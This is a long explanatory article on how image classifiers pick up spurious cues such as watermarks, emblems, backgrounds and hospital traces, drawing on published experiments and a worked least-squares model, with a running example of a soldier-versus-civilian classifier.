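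One experiment used images made of two small pictures, one above the other. Images with one label had a handwritten 0 above a car, and images with the other label had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either picture was enough to tell the labels apart, and one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. But after training on 50,000 stacked images, all four networks tested relied only on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their decisions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

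In that experiment the digit predicted the class perfectly, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. Shah and colleagues therefore built an artificial data set with one simple feature that was 95% predictive and several complex ones that were 100% predictive. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy. Adding it lowered accuracy to about 95%, and the networks then made no use of the complex features, even though these were still in the training data.

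Classifiers may be less likely to rely entirely on one cue in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of such reliance used partly artificial data because researchers lack a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Emblems, uniforms and equipment overlap and vary in real pictures of soldiers, and a classifier may well use all of them to some degree.

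### More data can change the preferred feature

A larger training set can make a network give up a simple cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. The best rule is the one that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + number of images × extra cost per image

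The extra bits per image measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but can need slightly fewer bits for each image, so it lowers the total only when there are enough images. The following bit counts for the soldier classifier are invented.

| What the rule uses | Cost of the rule | Extra cost per image | Total, 2,000 images | Total, 10,000 images | Total, 200,000 images |
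|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common emblem | 100 | 0.20 | 500 | 2,100 | 40,100 |
| Uniform and equipment | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| Those, plus the badge of every unit | 5,000 | 0.01 | 5,020 | 5,100 | 7,000 |

Using the emblem gives the lowest total at 2,000 images, and using uniform and equipment gives the lowest at 10,000. At 200,000, memorising the badges of individual units becomes worthwhile, but this may fail on a unit that the training set does not cover. More data can therefore first reduce the classifier's reliance on marks and later increase it.

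Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large. The digit's colour was a simple spurious cue. A column of pixels at the edge of the image held one of many watermark patterns, which predicted the label well but took a lot of memorising. They report that networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. However, the theory assumes that the mixture of images stays the same as the data set grows. Developers who add 200 pictures from one regiment change that mixture, and can make the regiment's emblem more predictive.

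### The source tag on horse photographs

Pascal VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare classifiers. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the images were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that the horse photographs often carried a copyright mark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports such a source tag at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse images, usually in the left corner. The benchmark's creators had not noticed it.

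One of the classifiers they examined used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local edge patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They noticed the tag in maps of which pixels contributed to its decisions, then edited pictures to test the tag's effect. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

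Standard test results did not reveal this. The classifier scored 80.5% average precision on horses, close to a deep network's 81.6%, because the test photographs had the same tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

The classifier learned to use the tag as a cue even though four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. The tag was useful because it seldom appeared in photographs of anything else, so its presence strongly suggested a horse, though its absence meant little. The regiment's emblem is similar in that it appears on only a small share of the soldiers in the training set, but perhaps on no civilians.

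The deep network did not use the tag, and its decision hardly changed without it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the Fisher-vector method describes different areas of the picture separately, which helps it use a mark that always appears in the same place. Second, the deep network had learned from the much larger and more varied ImageNet collection before its developers fine-tuned it on Pascal VOC.

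Deep networks can also rely on such cues. The same network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding its developers had added to make the images square, because the padding around an aeroplane usually continued a plain blue sky. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a deep network used the horse watermark in a different task, in which it had to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures.

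### The carton watermark

ImageNet, the collection that helped the deep network ignore the horse tag, also contains watermarked pictures. Many of its training pictures for the label "carton" have Chinese writing across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the writing names carton factories or their contact persons, and they suspect that it reflects how such pictures appear on the web. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have this writing, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, got only 48% of them right, compared with 76% over all 1,000 labels.

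Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark in Chinese characters over every validation image. The characters, which meant "shortcut", did not match the writing on the training images, so any effect had to come from the general look of the mark.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in average probability of "carton" (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
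|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, without training on ImageNet | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| Average of all models tested | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

The fall in overall accuracy overstates the effect of the shortcut. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, so much of the loss probably comes from the writing obscuring the object. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, because a mark that only obscured the object would not help a model recognise cartons.

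CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the web, and it can assign labels without further training. Its 12-point gain on cartons is only 6 pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per label. Still, every model in the comparison improved on cartons when the watermark was present. A larger data set doesn't remove a cue if the new pictures contain it too, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

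### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Developers who discover a cue may try to train the classifier not to use it. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain a second cue. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the classifier must tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95% of city cars appeared against a city background, and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars had matching country backgrounds and objects, such as cows.

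A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way scored 97.6% on test pictures with the same mixture. Its score fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.2 when only the object was. When both were unusual, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the other two drops, because the model could no longer use one cue to make up for the other.

Researchers have tried methods that use extra labels to discourage a shortcut. One of these, group DRO, gives more weight during training to the groups of pictures that the model handles worst.

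| Extra labels available | Training | Loss with unusual background (points) | Loss with unusual object (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | Standard | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Background only | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Object only | Standard | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Object only | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Standard training used the extra labels only to decide when to stop, which explains the small differences between its rows. When only one cue was labeled, Group DRO reduced the classifier's reliance on that cue but roughly doubled its reliance on the other. It reduced reliance on both when both were labeled. Li and colleagues named the shift to the unlabeled cue after Whac-A-Mole, the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

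The evidence from ImageNet supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, while the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of 3 pictures. For most of the methods tested, reliance on the background increased by well under one point.

A network trained on UrbanCars also changed cues without any intervention. After the first pass through the training data, its outputs agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, they agreed with the background in about 71% and with the object in more than 70%. If the developers of the soldier classifier blur the emblem in all 200 new pictures, the network may likewise start to rely on the desert behind the soldiers, or on which camera took the photographs.

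### The story of the tank detector

A popular story describes such a failure in a military classifier. In one common version, researchers train a neural network for the US Army on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers discover that it had learned to distinguish the weather, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

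The story may be apocryphal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions published since 1992, found no first-hand source for it. The details also differ between versions. In some, the tanks were in sunshine and the forest was under cloud, while in others the cue was the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. The events are set anywhere from the early days of neural networks to the Gulf War.

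The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that it was merely telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, and theirs was probably the project Fredkin heard about, according to the essay. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made it hard for the method to rely on the weather.

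The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and often start from a network trained on a large, varied collection. This is plausible for brightness but less reassuring for marks in general, since the carton watermark came from such a collection.

### Uniforms, lab coats and emblems

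No public experiment appears to have added pictures of insignia to a classifier's training set, retrained it and counted how many decisions changed for people without the insignia. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The account of the regiment's emblem and the bus driver is therefore an illustration. Experiments with tags, watermarks, backgrounds and neighbouring objects support its mechanism but not its numbers, and the tank story adds no evidence.

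None of the experiments above measured the effect of a uniform, a lab coat, a badge or a protective emblem. In the closest one, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict whether annotators had marked a face as "attractive", and varied how often the attractive faces in the training set were smiling. The more strongly smiling was correlated with the "attractive" label, the more it influenced the networks' decisions, again beyond what its predictive value justified. So a network can overuse an incidental detail of a person's appearance.

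The evidence is even more indirect for current vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and can answer questions about them. CLIP's response to the carton watermark shows that training on text and images from the web does not prevent a model from relying on such cues. But CLIP is an older model, and a watermark across a whole picture differs from a badge on a jacket. The result gives no estimate of how often a current model would mistake a security guard for a soldier or a person in a lab coat for a doctor.

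### When an emblem is legitimate evidence

Whether an emblem is a core feature or a spurious cue depends on the label. Only the emblem matters if the label is "wears the regiment's emblem". For "soldier", it is useful evidence to a classifier, as it is to a human observer, because armies issue uniforms and insignia partly so that others can recognise their members.

A mark is misleading evidence when it doesn't match the person's status, as with the bus driver's badge or a civilian's surplus jacket. A fighter can also wear a captured uniform, and anyone can copy a patch. A classifier that has learned to require the emblem will miss soldiers who work in plain clothes.

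Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, a red cross on a white background is the emblem of the medical services of armed forces. The red crescent has the same function, and a 2005 protocol added the red crystal. These emblems mark medical staff, hospitals and vehicles that the parties to a conflict must respect and protect.

The emblem only signals this protection, so a medic who has lost her armband is still protected. A fighter who puts one on gains no protection, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status. A medical unit can lose its protection, normally after a warning, if its members use the unit to commit acts harmful to the enemy. In peacetime, national Red Cross societies use the emblem to show that people or objects belong to them. The emblem is therefore strong evidence for the label "protected person", but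 it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that label.

The labels "soldier" and "civilian" do not always match who is legally protected from attack. A military medic belongs to the armed forces and wears their uniform, so "soldier" is the correct label, yet the law protects her. If most red crosses in the training set appear on civilian aid workers, the emblem will push her score toward "civilian", which is the wrong label but closer to her legal protection. If the developers then add many correctly labelled pictures of military medics, the emblem may start to push aid workers' scores toward "soldier".

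## How a handful of added images can create a new cue

The cues in most of the experiments above were common in the training data, but an update may introduce a mark that appears in a much smaller share of the pictures. The regiment's 200 photographs are about 1% of the soldier classifier's enlarged training set, and a developer might add only ten.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how many marked training images make a network associate the mark with a label. The number depends heavily on the mark. For the strongest mark they tried, one to three images were enough in a training set of 50,000 or more.

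### Marking a few training images

The researchers used CIFAR-10 and two other standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have 60,000 training images. In each run, the researchers chose a target label, such as "zero", "T-shirt" or "airplane", randomly picked some training images with that label, and added a fixed pattern to their pixel values. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered collection. The number of marked images ranged from 0 to 5,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

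Three of the seven patterns were small marks of increasing strength. Another three were random noise over the whole picture, also of increasing strength. The noise was identical in every marked image, so a network could learn to recognise it. The last pattern looked like the core feature of a different label, so pictures of a handwritten 0 received something resembling a 1.

To measure the result, Yang and colleagues defined the spurious score. They took each test image x, pasted the pattern into it, and checked whether the predicted probability of the target label rose by more than a threshold ε:

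probability of target for (x with pattern) − probability of target for x > ε

The spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the associated label by more than a threshold, ε. The threshold is one divided by the number of labels, which is 0.1 for the ten-label datasets used here. Suppose a network gives a picture of a ship a 2% probability of "airplane" without the pattern and 15% with it. The picture counts toward the score even though the network may still label it "ship". The score can therefore reveal a new cue before any label changes.

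### One to three images for the strongest pattern

Yang and colleagues repeated each measurement with five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none in all six combinations of collection and target label. The networks also learned to treat the pattern that resembled a 1 as a cue for "zero", so a feature that belongs to one label can become a cue for another.

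Weaker patterns had less effect. The researchers measured how far each pattern moved a picture in pixel values, and this distance correlated with the average spurious score at 0.91 for MNIST, 0.84 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the faintest small mark moved a picture by 0.84 on average, and the strongest noise moved it by 23.20.

The type of network mattered too. With fewer than 100 marked images, only the simplest networks, with no special structure for images, clearly learned the strongest of the small marks. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, needed slightly more examples. On CIFAR-10, the larger convolutional networks (several ResNets and VGG16) did not learn that mark. Size alone does not explain this, because VGG16, with about 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than a ResNet with 270,000.

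An emblem on a sleeve is more like the small marks than like noise over every pixel, so the figure of one to three images is a poor estimate for emblems, at least in convolutional networks.

In *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) did find an effect from a small mark on a single image. They put a five-by-five-pixel letter "A" near the corner of one training image in the same three collections. After training, they pasted either the "A" or a random patch into unrelated pictures and compared how much the network's output changed. The "A" changed the output more in several kinds of network, including convolutional ones.

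The two results are compatible. Hartley and Tsaftaris looked for any statistically significant difference, however small, while the spurious score counts only rises of more than 0.1. They also placed the "A" on images that had an unusually large influence on their own classification, because they expected a network to memorise details of those images most easily.

### Accuracy with and without the mark

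In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary test images, which do not contain the pattern, hardly changed. It stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, whatever the pattern or number of marked images, and between 97.6% and 98.3% for MNIST. The range for Fashion-MNIST was wider, from 85.9% to 90.3%, but the standard deviation was only one percentage point.

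The researchers then pasted the pattern into every test image that did not have the target label. This lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen the pattern in training, especially with strong noise, so some of the loss comes from the mark disturbing the picture, as with the carton watermark. Accuracy fell further once the training set contained around 10 to 100 marked images, or about 0.02% to 0.2% of the total.

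Adding one to three training images marked with the strongest pattern shifted the classifier's probabilities, but wrong labels became noticeably more common only after 10 or more. For some patterns and image collections, accuracy on marked pictures did not fall much even with a fairly large number of marked training images.

### Ten new pictures in a new setting

All these experiments altered pictures that were already in the training set. Yang and colleagues ran one further experiment that added new pictures, which is closer to an update. It used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs with 60 object labels and six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water.

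The researchers kept 70% of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. In each trial, they chose a setting and removed every training picture that showed it. They then chose a target label and added back a few pictures of that object in that setting, so that the setting appeared in training with only one label. For instance, the only training pictures with grass might show bicycles. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for twenty passes through the data.

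The researchers took all the test pictures that showed the setting with a different object, and counted how many the network gave the target label. For example, a photograph of a bear on grass that the network labeled "bicycle" would count as an error. They trained each version five times and compared the counts with those of networks trained without any pictures in that setting.

Adding ten pictures had a statistically significant effect in five of the nine trials. If the pictures had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect less than one significant result in nine. In the trials with dim light and grass, the effect was significant in every case by 100 pictures, and for bicycles on grass it became significant at 20.

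This is good evidence that a small number of natural, correctly labelled pictures can cause non-local changes. A bear and a bicycle have little in common, but adding pictures of one affected how the network classified the other, through the surroundings in those pictures. Earlier training on a large and varied collection did not prevent this. However, a significant effect can still be a small number of extra errors, and four of the nine trials showed no significant effect with ten pictures. The design also made the association perfect by ensuring that the setting appeared under only one label. In an ordinary update, some of the old pictures would probably show grass too.

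### Why the onset can be sudden

One marked image can be enough for one cue but far too few for another. A short least-squares calculation that follows a single feature, the cue, shows why.

Suppose that the classifier's other features stay fixed and leave a part r of the label unexplained on each marked image. If the target is 1 and the other features predict 0.5, then r is 0.5. Of the N training images, m have the cue at strength a. The cue feature also varies slightly across all N images for unrelated reasons, with variance v. Training chooses the weight w of the cue to minimise

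m × (r − w·a)² + N·v·w² + p·w²

The first term is the remaining error on the marked images. The second is the error that arises because the weight also turns the unrelated variation into changes in the predictions. The third is a penalty of strength p on large weights, which developers call weight decay. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = m·a·r / (m·a² + N·v + p)

On a marked image, the cue contributes w·a to the prediction. Dividing this by r gives the share of the unexplained label that the classifier assigns to the cue:

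share = m·a² / (m·a² + N·v + p)

The following table uses N = 60,000, a² = 10 and p = 1.

| Marked images (m) | Share with v = 0 | Share with v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 99% | 14% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |

A variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical fluctuation of 0.1, compared with a cue strength of about 3.2. Because this small fluctuation occurs in all 60,000 images, N·v is 600, which equals the contribution of 60 marked images to the formula. The cue therefore needs about 60 marked images to reach half of the unexplained label. Without the variation, a single marked image takes it past 90%.

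The onset is abrupt when the penalty is weak and nothing in the old pictures resembles the cue, as may be the case with a new emblem in strong colours. It is gradual when the old pictures already contain a lot of unrelated variation in the same feature. For example, if the feature responds to any round patch, then buttons, badges and company logos on civilians all add to v. The 200 old pictures with a round patch limited the shift in much the same way in the earlier calculation of influence.

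The value of v also determines whether a larger training set helps. With v = 0.01 and ten times as many old images, it would take about 600 marked images to reach a share of one half. With v = 0 and the same penalty, the extra old images would make no difference, since none of them bears on the cue.

Yang and colleagues analysed a fuller version of this problem, in which a linear model learns the core feature and the cue together. They also found a sharp rise near zero marked images when the cue is strong compared with the variation in its direction. Their estimate of where the rise ends includes a term of the same form, the sum of the variance and the penalty, divided by the squared strength of the cue. They do not claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks.

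An experiment on a toy problem supports the role of v in networks. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, used points with two informative coordinates and a third that was zero in every training point except one. They trained 500 networks with different seeds, and 82.6% learned to associate the third coordinate with that point's label. With random noise added to the third coordinate of the training points, the figure was 41.4%. The noise did not remove the effect entirely, partly because the researchers counted any significant rise in the label's probability as a learned association.

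The formula describes the end of training, but real training stops earlier. Each gradient step on a marked image closes the remaining gap by a fraction proportional to a². A faint mark may therefore have little effect even when v is zero, which fits the lower spurious scores for weak patterns.

The same reasoning suggests that a network can keep a cue after the images that created it are removed. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern from 3 to 100 marked images, deleted those images and trained on the rest for another 70 passes. The spurious scores stayed about the same. If no remaining image contains anything like the cue, only a penalty on large weights can reduce the cue's weight, because no image produces a gradient that would. Correcting the networks with influence functions did not remove the cue either.

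Data poisoning exploits the same sensitivity. An attacker who can add a few marked images to a training set may later be able to use that mark to change the classifier's decisions.

### When other features already explain the label

The share in the formula is a share of r, the part of the label that the other features don't explain. With one marked image and v = 0, the cue contributes 0.45 to the prediction if r is 0.5, but only 0.018 if r is 0.02. If the core features already explain the label fully, r is zero and the classifier learns nothing about the cue, however many marked images the developers add.

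Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this with CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the unaltered pictures and used its errors early in training to rank how hard each picture was. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 training pictures with one label, using the easiest pictures in one version and the hardest in the other. After training new networks on each version, they drew the same line on test pictures with a different label and counted how many the networks gave the first label.

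The networks relied heavily on the line when it was on the 100 hardest pictures, but little or not at all when it was on the 100 easiest. The line and the number of marked pictures were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the pictures the line was added to. This experiment also measured wrong labels, so it is stronger evidence about flips than the spurious score.

This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which bare portraits of soldiers moved the civilian's score much more than pictures with full equipment did.

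However, developers who retrain from random weights can't assume that easy pictures are harmless. At the start of training, the network hasn't yet learned the core features, so r is large for every picture, and the cue can gain weight before the core features do. The softmax loss also never reaches zero, so even a well-classified picture keeps slightly changing the weight of every feature it contains. Yang and colleagues chose their marked images at random, and most MNIST digits are easy for a network to classify, yet a few marked images were enough for the network to learn the strongest pattern. Hartley and Tsaftaris found only a weak correlation between how strongly a network learned the "A" and how hard the marked image was to learn.

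A detail of a person's appearance can also become a cue in this way. Mulchandani and Kim trained networks to label photographs of celebrities as male or female. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Networks trained without any pictures of glasses had high accuracy on women with glasses, but accuracy fell significantly when the men with glasses were included. Those men were far more than a handful, but the networks used glasses as a cue even though 90% of the men didn't wear them.

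### One photograph with a pink background

*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019), a paper on privacy, includes an example of a single unusual training picture. Leino and Fredrikson studied how someone with access to a finished model could work out whether a particular picture had been in its training set. They proposed that a network may use features that help only with the training pictures, and that this use reveals which pictures were in the set.

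Leino and Fredrikson's example is a small convolutional network that recognised faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs. One training picture of Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. They computed which regions of a picture contributed most to the label "Tony Blair". The most important region was his face in three test pictures of him, but the pink background in the training picture.

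The version of the collection used in the experiments had 1,140 photographs of five people, and the network trained on it reached 99.3% accuracy on training pictures but 82.9% on test pictures. This gap suggests that the network fitted some training pictures using details that do not help with new ones. In terms of the formula, the face may not have fully explained the label in that one picture, and hardly any other picture had a pink background to limit the weight on that feature.

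The "Tony Blair" example shows which part of one training picture the network relied on. It does not establish Yang and colleagues' broader claim that the classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. Testing that claim would require putting other people in front of the same background and checking whether their scores for "Tony Blair" rose. The spurious score is based on this kind of test, so the experiments with pasted patterns are better evidence that a cue affects other pictures.

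In the X-ray experiment, Hartley and colleagues added the invented patient name "JOHN" to the corner of one chest X-ray in a training set and covered the same corner of the other X-rays with a black rectangle. This removed the unrelated variation in that corner, which corresponds to v = 0. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's decision highlighted the name. A classifier that has learned this cue might misdiagnose another patient called John if his name is left on the X-ray.

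### Cues in larger models

The counts of one, three or ten images come from small networks trained from scratch and from one pretrained ResNet-50. They do not apply directly to the large models of 2025 and 2026, which are trained on more varied data and often without a fixed list of labels.

Recent work shows that larger pretrained models rely on spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from errors that a strong vision-language model made on questions about real photographs. People, with a model's help, picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, and the study then tested several models on artificial pictures with and without that cue. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traced connections between features inside a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet. Its method found spurious cues for labels such as "freight car"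 and "hummingbird" without anyone having to inspect the pictures.

Both methods start from a trained model, so they can find a cue but don't show how many training images created it. Measuring that number would require training the same large model several times with 0, 1, 10 and 100 marked images, as Yang and colleagues did with small models. The formula doesn't settle the question either. A larger and more varied collection raises N·v for common features such as grass or round patches, which should delay the onset of cues based on them, but not of a cue based on a mark that appears nowhere else in the data.

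## How data from a new source can make a classifier worse

Developers who need more pictures often get them from a second organisation, such as another hospital or photo agency. Even if both collections have correct labels and no spurious cues, merging them can create one, because pictures usually carry traces of their source and the labels are rarely equally common in both collections.

### A cue that neither collection contains

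Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less*, using public collections of chest X-rays. One collection, MIMIC, has about 243,000 images, of which 6.82% are labeled "pneumonia". Another, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has about 113,000 images, of which 1.31% have that label.

When a classifier is trained only on MIMIC or only on NIH, detecting an image's source does not help it predict the label, because every training image has the same source. In the merged collection, however, the hospital predicts the label. The odds of pneumonia, which are the number of images with it divided by the number without it, are 0.0682 / 0.9318 = 0.0732 in MIMIC and 0.0131 / 0.9869 = 0.0133 in NIH, so they are about 5.5 times as high in MIMIC. Any feature that distinguishes the two hospitals, such as scanner contrast, can therefore lower the training loss.

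Suppose that a patient's X-ray shows signs that are 30 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are 30 times the odds at that hospital:

- For a MIMIC image, 30 × 0.0732 = 2.2, a probability of 69%.
- For an NIH image, 30 × 0.0133 = 0.4, a probability of 28%.

A classifier trained only on MIMIC images has learned MIMIC's rate of pneumonia. If it applies that rate to NIH images, it gives an NIH patient with these signs a 69% probability of pneumonia and the label "pneumonia". After the developers add the NIH images to the training data, the classifier can recognise the hospital and lower the probability to 28%. If the patient does have pneumonia, this is a negative flip caused by adding correctly labelled images from the patient's own hospital.

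The lower probability is accurate for NIH as a whole, since most NIH patients with these signs are healthy, and average accuracy there improves. But the classifier is more likely to miss pneumonia in the minority who are ill. If a third hospital has scanners like NIH's but a much higher rate of pneumonia, the cue becomes misleading for all its patients.

The soldier classifier would be a more extreme case if one army photographer had taken all 200 of the regiment's photographs, because every picture from that source would have the label "soldier".

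### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues used four collections: MIMIC, NIH, CheXpert and PadChest. They trained classifiers for nine yes-or-no labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding". For each label they trained on each collection alone and on each of the six possible pairs, with three seeds each, for a total of 270 runs. Every run used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, starting from ImageNet weights.

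They judged the classifiers by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. A test set from two hospitals has four groups, because each hospital has patients with and without the disease. Average accuracy can hide a failure on one group. A classifier that never reports pneumonia classifies 98.7% of NIH images correctly but misses every NIH patient who has it.

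The researchers compared classifiers trained on images from one hospital with classifiers trained on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested each pair on held-out images from both hospitals. This favours adding data, because the extra training images come from a hospital in the test. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). Part of the benefit in the other cases came simply from having more images. When the researchers cut each merged training set to the size of the single-hospital set, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

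These percentages alone are weak evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a cue. If the second hospital had no effect, random variation between training runs would still lower about half of the results. The changes within each group are more informative. A classifier that uses the hospital should improve on ill patients at hospitals where the disease is common and on healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and it should get worse on the other two groups. Accuracy moved this way in 37 of the 47 worsened cases. Better recognition of the disease itself should not lower accuracy on any group.

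Adding NIH lowered worst-group accuracy most often, in 59% of cases, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC. For most diseases, the result was worse when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. This fits the example of the NIH patient, whose predicted probability of pneumonia fell because the added images were mostly of people without it.

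A difference in disease rates between hospitals did not always make the classifier worse. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 2.5% in NIH to 17% in MIMIC, yet adding a second hospital nearly always helped with that label. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise than pneumonia, so the classifier has less need to use the hospital as a cue. The least-squares formula for cues also predicts this, because a cue gains little weight when other features already explain the label.

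Many of these classifiers were poor to begin with. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia. For a rare disease, a hospital would probably set the threshold for a positive result well below a probability of one half, which would catch more of the ill patients. The study did not test how much of the harm would remain with a lower threshold.

### Traces of the hospital in the image

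Compton and colleagues also trained networks to identify an X-ray's hospital from a small square cut from the centre of the image. With an 8-by-8-pixel square, a network chose correctly among four hospitals 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In an easier test with two classes, it was right 99.6% of the time.

The disease classifiers had also learned to represent which hospital an image came from. The researchers took the features from the last layer before the scores and trained a linear classifier on them to identify the hospital. This linear classifier was almost always right, even for hospitals the disease classifier had never seen. The same features predicted the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy.

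The presence of this information doesn't prove that the disease scores depend on it, which is why the changes in group accuracy matter. But the cue would be hard to remove, because the information was spread over many features. If developers cover a hospital's tag in the corner of each X-ray, the other traces remain, and the classifier may rely on those instead. The UrbanCars networks did this when training discouraged only one of two cues.

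### Balancing the two sources

If the disease is equally common in both collections, the hospital alone no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues made the rates equal by deleting images without the disease from the collection where it was rarer.

The method can require developers to delete most of their images. NIH has about 113,000 images, including about 1,480 with pneumonia. For pneumonia images to make up 6.82% of the collection, the developers would have to cut it to about 21,700 images, deleting about 91,000.

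| Effect of adding the second hospital unbalanced | Comparisons | Effect of balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | Better than unbalanced in 45, and better than one hospital alone in 33 |
| Worst-group accuracy did not fall | 61 | Worse than unbalanced in 26 |

Balancing helped in nearly all the cases where adding data from the second hospital had done harm, but in 14 of those 47 cases, leaving that data out would still have worked better. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing often removed some of the benefit, partly because balancing discards data. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of all comparisons, but in only 16% when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size.

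Balancing can also fail, regardless of size, when a scanner affects the same image feature as the disease. For example, pneumonia might raise a measure of lung haziness by 1, and the scanner at one of the hospitals might do the same. A reading of 1 could then come from a healthy patient on that scanner or an ill patient on the clearer one, even if disease rates are equal at both hospitals. If the classifier can identify the scanner with certainty, it can correct for the haze. Otherwise, any label it gives to a reading of 1 will be wrong for one of the two groups.

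Compton and colleagues generalize this argument, based on theoretical work by Puli and colleagues. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and label, but the two can remain linked among images that look alike to the classifier. The results for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, are consistent with this. Balancing failed most often for that label, and the features of its classifiers identified the hospital less reliably (93%) than those for other labels (99%).

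The study covered only chest X-rays, one type of network and one way of balancing the data. Giving more weight to the rarer combinations of hospital and label would also balance the data, without deleting images, but the researchers note that earlier work found that the two methods gave similar results.

### More data or more similar data

A new source can also differ in ways that have little to do with how common each label is. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe adding data from a new source as a trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. More examples reduce the random error in what a model learns, but examples from elsewhere can make the training data less like the cases the model will face.

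Their simplest model has a home source of n₁ examples and a second source that supplies the rest of a training set of size n. If distances between data sets combined in proportion to size, then

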